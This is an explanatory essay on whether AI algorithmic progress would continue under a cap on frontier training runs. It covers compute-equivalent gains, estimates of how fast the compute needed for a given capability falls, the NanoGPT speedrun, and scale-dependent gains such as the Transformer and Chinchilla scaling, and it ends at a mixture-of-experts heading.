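# Whether algorithmic progress would continue during a pause on frontier AI training

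## What a frontier training pause stops and what it leaves running

A frontier training pause is a rule or agreement that forbids AI training runs above a set size but allows smaller runs and the use of existing models. Some people expect researchers to keep finding ways to get more capability from each unit of computing power during a pause, so that AI would jump ahead once it ended. Others expect much less progress, because many important advances appear, or can be confirmed, only in very large runs.

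Export controls on chips raise the same question. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that restricting hardware could slow AI meaningfully if new methods need large amounts of computing power, but may achieve far less than its backers expect if they do not. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers reach a given level of capability. A cap on training runs is one of the simplest ways to attempt this.

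### Compute, loss and algorithmic progress

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took much less, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

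Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text, and its average error is called the pretraining loss. Post-training then shapes the model, for example by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training, although reinforcement learning is where models learn to solve science problems and write code. So a developer could keep improving a model through post-training even if a pause stopped all new frontier pretraining.

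Loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more compute. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or training compute. The relation follows a power law, which, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains, looks like a straight line when both axes of the plot are logarithmic. In its barest form, ignoring any floor below which loss cannot fall, the law for compute is

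$L = aC^{-b}$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is training compute, and researchers fit the constants $a$ and $b$ to a series of runs.

Algorithmic progress, sometimes called software progress, is any improvement in methods or data that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an older method's performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the CEG of the methods in use.

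*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP, and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and newer methods. The scaling curve of the 2025 methods shows that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3. Effective compute, measured against the 2025 methods, has risen tenfold, by a factor of 3 from the larger run and 3.3 from better methods. A pause that held training runs at the 2025 size would remove the factor of 3, and the dispute is about how much of the factor of 3.3 would remain.

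Some algorithmic progress would probably stop during a pause on frontier AI training. In Davidson's example, the company could also run the 2026 methods at the 2025 size and might find that they match only what the old methods do with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a gain of 2.5. The gain is 3.3 rather than 2.5 only because the new methods also got a bigger run. A scale-independent gain has the same factor in small and large training runs, while a scale-dependent gain has a factor that changes, and usually grows, with the size of the run.

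The scaling law makes the distinction exact. Suppose the new method has constants $a'$ and $b'$. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute that the old method would need gives

$\mathrm{CEG}(C) = (a/a')^{1/b} \, C^{\,b'/b - 1}$

for a run of size $C$ with the new method. If the exponents are equal, $C$ drops out and the gain is the same everywhere. If the new exponent is only a tenth larger, the gain grows by a factor of about 1.26 with every tenfold increase in compute, and by about 3.2 over five such increases. Small differences in slope, which are hard to see in cheap experiments, turn into large differences at the frontier.

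Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Bigger training runs and better methods both lower loss, so published loss curves do not settle which of the two is responsible for the progress.

### From an idea to a final run

Researchers usually first try a new method in an experiment that uses little compute. They change one thing, such as the rule for adjusting the model's internal numbers or the mix of training text, train one small model with the change and one without it, and compare the losses. The established method has an advantage because people have spent a long time tuning its settings. A method whose benefit grows with scale can lose this comparison and never be tested again. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of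 Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that with more compute per experiment, such a method beats the well-tuned baseline more easily, and researchers need less taste to recognize its value.

If the idea survives, the team repeats the comparison at growing sizes and fits a scaling law to each method. Forethought notes that one test would be enough if researchers knew in advance that the gain didn't depend on scale. They don't know this, and a gain that does depend on scale needs tests at many sizes to trace how it changes. On the logarithmic plot, parallel lines suggest that the gain will carry over to the final run unchanged. Lines that spread apart suggest a bigger gain, and lines that converge suggest a smaller one.

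Then someone has to decide whether to trust the extrapolation. If the final run is a hundred times larger than the largest test, they have to trust a trend well beyond the last data point and guess that the new method will work with every other change the team wants to make. A wrong guess spoils the company's most expensive run.

The final run uses the method and also shows the team whether the extrapolation held. Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, thinks a laboratory's 10²⁸ FLOP run would go better if it had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier, though he says it is unclear how much better. The finished model can then help with the next round of research.

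### What each restriction removes

A "pause" can mean several different rules. A per-run cap limits the compute used in each training run. A total-compute cap limits all the compute a developer may use in a given period, so it also reduces experiment compute, which is compute used for research runs rather than for the final training of a released model. A research ban forbids experiments of any size.

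Suppose a laboratory can use 10²⁷ FLOP a year for experiments. A per-run cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would still allow it a thousand runs at the limit each year. A total cap of 10²⁵ FLOP a year would allow it only ten runs of that size, or one run ten times larger.

| Step | Per-run cap | Total-compute cap | Ban on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap test on a small model | Continues | Continues, with fewer tests | Stops |
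| Repeats at growing sizes | Continue up to the cap | Continue, but one large repeat costs many small tests | Stop |
| Decision to trust the result | Needs a longer extrapolation | Rests on fewer data points | Has no new results to go on |
| Use in the final run | Stops above the cap | Continues if the budget covers it | Continues with methods already known |

As the last column shows, a research ban alone would not pause frontier training, because companies could keep scaling up with the methods they have.

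One current proposal resembles a total-compute cap but limits a share of compute rather than an amount. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to disclose how they divide their compute, have an auditor check it, and hold capabilities research to a fixed percentage, such as 15%. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare this with a "deployment lag", under which a developer may use only models that are some months old for its AI research. A lag leaves every step in the table legal but slows them by giving researchers weaker AI assistants.

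The height of a cap matters as much as its type. Participants in a 2023 debate on pausing AI, summarized in Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* on Astral Codex Ten, had in mind a ban on models with, for example, more training compute than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Smaller models would stay legal, possibly under a regulator. McCandlish's figures suggest that a looser cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of capability. That count includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, although a reply there notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. McCandlish credits much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for regulating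 large developers' models, which would trigger oversight rather than a ban.

### Three kinds of gain

Under a per-run cap, what happens to a new method depends on the size of run at which it works and the size at which researchers can tell that it works.

Developers can use some gains under the cap. If a developer may train with 10²⁴ FLOP and finds a way to get twice as much out of them, the models it can legally train improve immediately. A fixed limit on FLOP therefore restricts capability less over time. Existing models can also become more useful. *How much benefit does a pause pace cost us* (2026) describes a hypothetical pause in which people still fine-tune these models with a small fraction of the original compute, rewrite the harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), and reorganize companies around the models. Society sees the effects of all these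 gains during the pause because developers use them as they find them.

Other gains come from small runs and accumulate without being tested in large ones. A useful scale-independent method improves legal models today and could later be used in the larger runs that the cap forbids. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe this stockpile in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, which considers a limit on pretraining loss, a measure similar to a compute cap. They argue that companies would still have an incentive to improve their algorithms and would accumulate progress they had discovered but not used. Someone could leak or steal it, and a company that broke the limit or outlasted it could progress very quickly back toward the old trend.

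The value of the stockpile is uncertain, because some of these methods will do better at full size than in the tests and others will do worse. Forethought cites a finding that filtering training data helps when compute is scarce but stops being worthwhile when compute is plentiful. Ten gains of 1.5 times each, all untested at full size, would multiply to about 58 times on paper, but a laboratory would be rash to count on anything like that.

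Some gains also show up only in large runs. Davidson's example, again with invented numbers, is the mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of a model for each piece of text. It might save 10% of compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but cut the requirement fourfold at 10²⁵. A researcher limited to 10²⁰ would see only the 10% saving, perhaps with some extra engineering trouble, and drop the idea. Forethought describes possible improvements as separate pools, each of which becomes available once the largest runs are big enough for its improvements to matter. A per-run cap keeps the pools that require larger runs out of reach.

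Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Even a clumsy version first tried in 2026 would obviously beat the older design, because the Transformer's advantage is so large at present scales. By the same logic, the first large training runs after a pause could turn up several new methods in quick succession. Progress would then be fast, but companies would not have these methods ready on the day the cap lifts. They would find them only as quickly as they could complete large runs.

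### The algorithmic overhang

An overhang is capability that developers could reach quickly once a restriction is lifted, because its ingredients accumulated in the meantime. The best-known version of the argument is about chips. The algorithmic version holds only if researchers keep finding better methods while the cap is in force, the methods work in training runs far larger than those used to develop them, the cap ends abruptly or somebody evades it, and developers can adopt the accumulated methods all at once. If all four conditions hold, several years of improvement arrive in one or two model generations, with little time to find and fix problems.

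Alexander treated the first of these as close to obvious, writing in Astral Codex Ten in 2023 that a pause "might slow algorithmic progress very slightly" because researchers would have fewer big AIs on which to test new algorithms. The remark deserves less weight than later repetitions of it might suggest, because it concerned a six-month pause, came with no estimate, and was part of an argument mostly about hardware, which a pause would not slow at all. Six months may be too short for a missing large run to matter. Over several years, the closed pools would stay closed and researchers would have to extrapolate further without testing the results.

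In *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman is more doubtful about the whole argument. A cap leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or developers get around it, and only if they can then catch up with the path they would otherwise have followed. Growth could instead resume at its old rate, and Stein-Perlman expects the outcome to fall somewhere in between. Full catch-up seems unlikely to Stein-Perlman because a pause interrupts two sources of progress. Laboratories learn from each large run how to do the next, and better models lead to further progress by speeding up research, bringing in revenue and investment, attracting talented staff and generating useful data.

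The same essay doubts that laboratories barred from scaling would shift their efforts to algorithms. It argues that staff who build large training systems may not be much use for inventing methods, that money is not what limits algorithmic research, and that a laboratory capable of much more algorithmic progress would probably have been making it already. A footnote adds that some algorithmic improvements become possible or worthwhile only at larger scale.

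These are guesses about how laboratories work, as Stein-Perlman more or less says, and they overlook the possibility that a pause could redirect research even if total effort did not increase. Researchers who expect ten times the compute next year look for methods that will exploit it. If they knew their compute would stay fixed, they would have reason to look for other methods, and might find efficiency gains they would not otherwise have sought.

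Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, took the opposite view from Stein-Perlman. Byrnes (2023), *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, starts from the belief that large language models will not lead to AI that transforms the world, and that some other kind of algorithm will. On that view, a cap on giant training runs restrains the wrong activity, since GPT-4-scale compute, or much less, would be enough once the right algorithm existed. Byrnes guessed that scaling and algorithmic research compete, so that holding back scaling would speed up algorithmic research.

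A reader objected that better language models speed up all research, including the search for whatever replaces them. Byrnes replied to the comment with reasons on each side. Algorithmic progress might slow because AI coding and research assistants would be worse than they would otherwise have become, because progress may require many runs of GPT-4's size or larger, and because lower profits would leave less to reinvest. It might speed up because giant runs may distract from algorithmic work, and because reaching the cutting edge would become cheaper, so a wider range of researchers and companies could compete, and would do so on algorithms rather than size. Byrnes judged that a pause would probably produce more algorithmic progress on balance, "but I don't have great confidence". The reader was not persuaded and doubted that a pause would add much to the field's existing effort.

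In a June 2026 update, Byrnes stood by the post apart from its use of the word "plateau". However, one item on the list now looks dated, because in 2023 Byrnes treated AI assistants as just another useful programming tool. McCandlish now expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs do not grow much. This makes assistants more important both to what a pause would stop and to what it would leave running. A pause would hold back the next generation of assistants, which is a larger loss than it seemed in 2023, but researchers could keep using the present generation on small experiments and would have every incentive to learn as much as possible from them.

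## How fast the compute needed for a given capability has been falling

Forecasts of algorithmic progress during a pause usually start from its past rate. Most published estimates find that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling severalfold a year, and the exact rate matters a great deal because it compounds. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a laboratory capped at 10²⁵ FLOP can after two years do what used to take 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10²⁷ FLOP if it falls tenfold a year.

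Nearly all of these estimates come from records of past models, not from experiments. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho describes two ways of making them. Some researchers pick a capability and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it. Others fit a statistical model to data on compute, release dates and performance.

### Following the cheapest model

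Researchers can measure algorithmic progress with little mathematics by tracking the least training compute used to reach a fixed level of capability, such as a benchmark score. They list each model that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then plot compute on a logarithmic scale against release date. The slope of a line through these points gives the rate of progress.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, estimated how fast the compute needed for a given capability fell among models from 2023 to 2025. Scher measured capability with an index that combines several benchmarks and calculated a separate rate for each score level. Averaging these rates, with the levels weighted by judgment, gave a reduction of 1.76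 orders of magnitude a year, or about 60-fold. The median rate was only 16-fold a year.

The median deserves more trust than the average, which a few very steep lines can pull up. At one score level, Ho points out, the compute requirement appears to fall by a factor of 30,000 a year. Ho also discusses GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements fell that much every month, they would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. More likely, OpenAI already had more efficient methods than xAI when Grok 4 came out. Taking earlier research into account, Scher estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

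The choice of capability level can also change the measured rate. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) tried several accuracy thresholds on the same image-recognition task. The compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, about a threefold reduction per year. For 88% accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months, nearly a 250,000-fold reduction per year.

Even a reliable estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls would measure how quickly developers catch up with existing models. Once someone has built a model, others know that its capabilities are achievable and can train smaller models on its output. During a pause, developers working under the compute cap could keep closing the gap to the best existing models in this way. The estimates are much weaker evidence of how quickly developers could surpass those models with capped compute.

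### Fitting a statistical model

The best-known estimate is that of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and assumed that better methods steadily raise the value of every parameter (a number that the model adjusts during training) and of every piece of training text. Their main equation is, in simplified notation,

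$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{gT})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{hT})^{\beta}}$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the amount of training data and $T$ the time in years. The researchers fit the remaining constants to the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$, so better methods alone multiply effective compute by $e^{g+h}$ each year. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which is a little under 3 times a year. This covers pretraining only.

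Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a capability score, which they built by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that the score $S$ rises with the logarithm of training compute $C$:

$S = k \ln C + b$

Here $k$ is how much extra compute helps and $b$ is the quality of the methods. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$. The value used for $k$, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained at several sizes with one recipe. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute requirement fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year. But $k$ is estimated from only twelve models, and the result is very sensitive to it. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 a year,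 while using the Llama 3.1 family alone gives a factor of 20.

The same fit implies that more than half of all progress would continue during a pause, provided that algorithmic gains don't depend on scale. With training compute fixed, better methods alone would raise the score by about 0.3 units a year, while the frontier has been rising by 0.55. The equation assumes scale independence because it uses one $k$ for all methods and all sizes. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did not have enough data to test it.

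| Estimate | Approach | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistical model of loss | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Statistical model of benchmark scores | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Cheapest model | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher, for MIRI (2025) | Cheapest model | 60× average, 16× median | 2× to 200× around an overall guess of 20× |
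| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI (2026) | Judgment from all the evidence | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Ho's estimate of a tenfold fall in compute per year is a rough best guess with an 80% interval. It includes post-training, which the other estimates mostly miss because companies publish so little about how much compute they use for it. Ho believes the compute needed falls severalfold each year mainly because different approaches all point to a rate of that size. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all rely on small datasets and on benchmarks, which developers can train for without improving the model much elsewhere.

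### Laboratories with better and worse methods

In the 2024 equation, the quality of methods depends only on the date, so every laboratory training a model in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this is hard to believe and that the error does not average out, because laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after seeing in smaller experiments how good their methods are.

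The resulting bias can make algorithmic progress look slower or faster than it was. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates progress. If good methods let laboratories use less data, the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. With true progress set at 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when data and quality of methods had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes of these errors seriously, since they depend on how much the simulated laboratories differ.

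One comparison suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments that keep the methods fixed put the exponent $\beta$, which measures how quickly more data lowers loss, at about 0.37, while the 2024 study got about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, so an exponent nine times too small makes the exponential growth rate nine times too large. If this held for the whole estimate, progress of 3 times a year would shrink to the ninth root of 3, or about 13% a year.

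Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset, but Ho concedes in a later essay that the objection may be devastating.

A rate as low as 13% does not fit well with another case in Ho's essay. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates from this that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. Both models come from the same company, so differences between laboratories can't explain the gap, although training on the output of larger models might explain part of it.

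### Falling prices are a separate matter

By most estimates, the price of using AI models has fallen faster than the compute needed to train them to a given capability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the price per token (a word or piece of a word) falls by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year at fixed benchmark performance. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers account for part of this. After adjusting for both, the study estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of about 3 a year.

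That figure happens to match the 2024 estimate for training, but it measures the fall in the price of using models. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that this fall comes mostly from developers training small models to imitate ever-better large ones. A model that is cheap to run may therefore depend on a larger one that was expensive to train. Lower prices for use also don't loosen a cap on training runs, though they could let researchers afford more help from existing models.

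The price of training also depends on several factors. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who can now train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's leading model of 2019, on a set of standard tests for about $73. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on GPT-2, so the cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5 times a year. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 2.5 to using the hardware better, 5 to better learning methods and 8 to better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, by a combined factor of 40, or about 1.7 times a year.

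### Rates from a period of growing training runs

All of these rates come from years in which training runs were growing quickly. According to Ho and colleagues, the compute used in large runs grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. Their estimate, when extrapolated, implies that better methods were equivalent to a further 22,000-fold increase in compute over the same period, but they did not directly observe a gain that large in their data. They also caution that compute grew as methods improved, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

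Byrnes illustrates the problem with a hypothetical in which the field switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then invented nothing for seven years, while training runs kept growing. If the Transformer's advantage over the older design was ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, the statistical method would show an extra tenfold of algorithmic progress over those seven years, even though nothing was invented. A pause would end that kind of progress at once, because it came entirely from larger runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same problem for forecasts of how fast AI could improve itself, since estimates from this period may attribute to software gains that only rising compute made possible.

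Tracking the model that reaches each capability level with the least compute avoids some of this, because the later models on each level's trend line are smaller than the first. But someone had to train the larger model first, and newer capability levels usually enter the data when someone does a bigger training run. If gains grow with scale, the lines for those levels will be steeper.

Byrnes concludes that, apart from the Transformer, improvements to the core learning methods have probably raised compute efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. This estimate excludes better data, longer context windows and reinforcement learning. Byrnes acknowledges having no experience of training language models, and several of the factors behind the total are guesses. Still, experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) give the low figure some support,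 since they found much smaller total gains at small scale than the usual rates imply.

Some evidence points the other way. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before the February 2026 essay even though training compute grew little, and thinks better data are the more likely explanation. This is the closest the frontier has come to a pause, but it covers only one year, and laboratories could still run experiments as large as they liked.

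### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is the closest thing to a record of progress at a fixed model size. Contestants race to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The main track allows about 124 million active parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Contestants may change the model's design and the training procedure but not the data, and they publish the code for every record.

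The starting point was Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that 36 contributors had cut the time to 1.43 minutes by March 2026, setting 77 records, four of them jointly with AI agents. That is 31 times faster in under two years, a speedup of more than sixfold per year.

Much of that speed came from catching up with published research. METR sorted the records by the source of each idea and found that ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas adapted from earlier work another 3 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. Developers later used one of those inventions, the Muon optimizer, to train much larger models. For a pause, the split matters more than the total because the contestants kept their own runs small but could borrow ideas from a field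 that was free to train at any size, and a pause would cut off some of those ideas.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), corrects for the catching up by counting from 2019, when OpenAI trained the original GPT-2. The FLOP needed fell about thirtyfold over those seven years, or by a factor of 1.61 a year. METR reports that Whitfill's separate analysis of the contest gives a similar rate. Gundlach estimates that better use of the chips, which can shorten training without saving any operations, contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the life of the contest, since the starting code already used the hardware well.

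This rate excludes gains from better data, because the contest fixes the training data. Karpathy's reproduction matched the smallest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning with about a tenth as much training text, counting repeats. Including that tenfold saving raises the total saving to about 300-fold and the rate to about 2.2 times a year. Gundlach puts little weight on the higher figure. OpenAI published little about how it trained GPT-2 and probably trained it on the same text many times, so part of the tenfold saving comes from avoiding wasteful repetition. The newer text may also resemble the test more closely.

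Even 1.6 may be too high for methods that developers could use elsewhere. From 2019 to 2023, the contest's rate implies a total gain of 6.77 times, but the experiments by Gundlach's team predict only 2.85 times. Gundlach suspects that contestants have tuned their code to the contest and that some of their tricks work only at this model size, though the experiments may also have missed some real innovations. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. When contestants applied the improvements to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gains were similar but slightly smaller.

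Records since then show that progress at a fixed size can be uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts that the time stayed near 3 minutes for the first half of 2025, then began to fall again. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) described dozens of failed experiments on the way to a record of 81.2 seconds, an improvement of 0.6 seconds. In October, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints looked up from short sequences of text. This roughly sixfold speedup was larger than that from all the earlier improvements since the start of 2025 combined. The hints may help far less in a large model, which gets enough training to learn common word sequences without them.

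## Efficiency gains that grow with the size of the training run

The n-gram hints that broke the speedrun record probably help small models more than large ones. Other methods help large models more, which makes past rates of progress a poor guide to progress during a pause.

The formula in the first section gave the compute-equivalent gain for a run of known size with the new method. The calculation can also start from a run of size $C$ with the old method. If the old method's loss follows $L = aC^{-\alpha}$ and the new method's follows $L = bC^{-\beta}$, setting the two losses equal as before gives

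$\mathrm{CEG}(C) = (a/b)^{1/\beta}\,C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$

The gain grows with $C$ when $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$ and shrinks when $\beta$ is smaller, as seems to happen with filtering training data.

If the old and new methods appear as straight lines with different slopes on a logarithmic plot, the lines must cross, and the new method is worse on one side of the crossing.

### Replacing one component at a time

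The most direct evidence on which methods yield larger efficiency gains in larger training runs comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. They took a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They tried several learning rates (how far each training step adjusts the model) for every variant, so that a badly chosen rate wouldn't make a method look worse than it was.

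| Change from older to newer component | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization (rescaling the numbers inside the network) after each layer → before it | 1.87× |
| Optimizer: stochastic gradient descent → AdamW | 1.67× |
| Encoding of word positions: sinusoidal → rotary | 1.44× |
| Activation function: GeLU → SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Type of normalization: LayerNorm → RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

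Most of these gains are small. The team also noticed that papers introducing a method tend to report a larger gain from it than later papers that include it only as a comparison.

The gains don't multiply either. The researchers built a "retro" Transformer with four of the older components at once. Multiplying the separate results predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times more efficient, but it was only 1.33 times more efficient. Similarly, when they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that came before it, multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The likely reason is that the parts of a modern model work well together, so putting a single old part into it reduces efficiency more than that part did in an older model.

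The size of the shortfall depends on the measurement method. Fitted scaling curves give 1.33, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction. Still, the result is a reason for caution when adding up the gains from a stockpile of untested methods. The ten gains imagined in the first section combine to a 58-fold gain on paper. If they fell short by the same proportion, in logarithms, as the gains in the LSTM comparison, the combined gain would be about 15-fold.

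### The Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary of the earlier text, while a Transformer can access all of that text directly. Gundlach's team trained both kinds at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 20 million for the LSTM and 29 million for the Transformer. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss, since no model can predict text perfectly, and fitted a scaling law to each kind.

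The LSTM's loss fell with an exponent of 0.067 and the Transformer's with an exponent of 0.093. Putting the published fits into the formula above gives

$\mathrm{CEG}(C) \approx 0.00024 \, C^{0.28}$

so the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Over the range of the experiments it rose from 7.9 times to 29. Extrapolated to the compute that developers were using in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, it comes to 77. The same curves cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better choice, although that is well below the range the team fitted.

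Two other estimates suggest that the extrapolation holds at least as far as 2017. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago, uses translation results from the original Transformer paper. The best earlier system for English to French took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a small Transformer did as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸. Sanderson's team estimated a gain of 20 to 50 times from this and a similar comparison. Ho and colleagues estimated about 60 times in their 2024 statistical study. The tasks and the systems compared differ, so the rough agreement is only mildly reassuring. No comparable check exists at 10²³ FLOP, where the largest claimed gains lie, because nobody trains LSTMs of that size.

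Most other changes barely affected the slope. Gundlach's team found little difference in scaling between the two optimizers, and cites a study that found the same for Muon, the optimizer that came out of the speedrun. The retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern one. The team treats these as practically the same, which is reasonable at the scale of its experiments. If the gap is real, though, it would increase the efficiency gain by about 10% with every tenfold increase in compute, doubling it between 10¹⁶ and 10²³ FLOP. Whether a method counts as scale-independent therefore depends partly on how far someone intends to scale it.

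### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The second major scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any additional compute to enlarge the model. With a hundred times more compute, this meant making the model about 29 times larger and using only 3.5 times more text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that the two should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each for the same increase in compute.

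Gundlach's team calculated the gain from switching from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's by assuming that the Chinchilla scaling law is true and working out how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's. Their formula gives a gain factor of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹ (where the two recipes agree), 1.8 at 10²¹ and about 7 at 10²³, so the gain doesn't follow a simple power law.

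A laboratory limited to runs of 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP would have found hardly anything wrong with the old recipe. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this is one reason the error survived until 2022. The error wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and exposing it took a series of expensive runs with different settings.

However, compute was only part of the problem. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to the small size of the models, to leaving some parameters out of the count, and to using the same warm-up period (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises) for models of every size. Without the last two mistakes, experiments on the same small models might have come closer to the right answer.

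### How much of past progress the two changes explain

The team used these pieces to estimate the total gain from the LSTM to the models of 2023. In the current version of the paper, the gain is 3,360-fold, or a factor of about 2.1 per year since 2012. Because gains multiply, the team measures each change's share in logarithms, and the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total. In ordinary terms, these two scale-dependent changes contributed about 1,270-fold and everything else combined contributed less than threefold.

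Commentators mostly quote an earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Forethought and Epoch AI both discuss its total gain of more than 20,000-fold (21,400 in the paper), and a summary by MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the research, attributes 91% of that gain to the two changes. Much of the difference from the current version comes from the end date, because the 21,400-fold gain was for the compute of 2025. For 2023, the earlier version estimated a 6,930-fold gain, which is also the figure in the paper's conference listing. The current estimate for that year is about half as large, but the share due to scale-dependent changes is almost the same.

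The 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate is more than six times the lower, reconstructed total. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations might explain the difference, or the statistical estimate might be too high.

### Mixture-of-experts models

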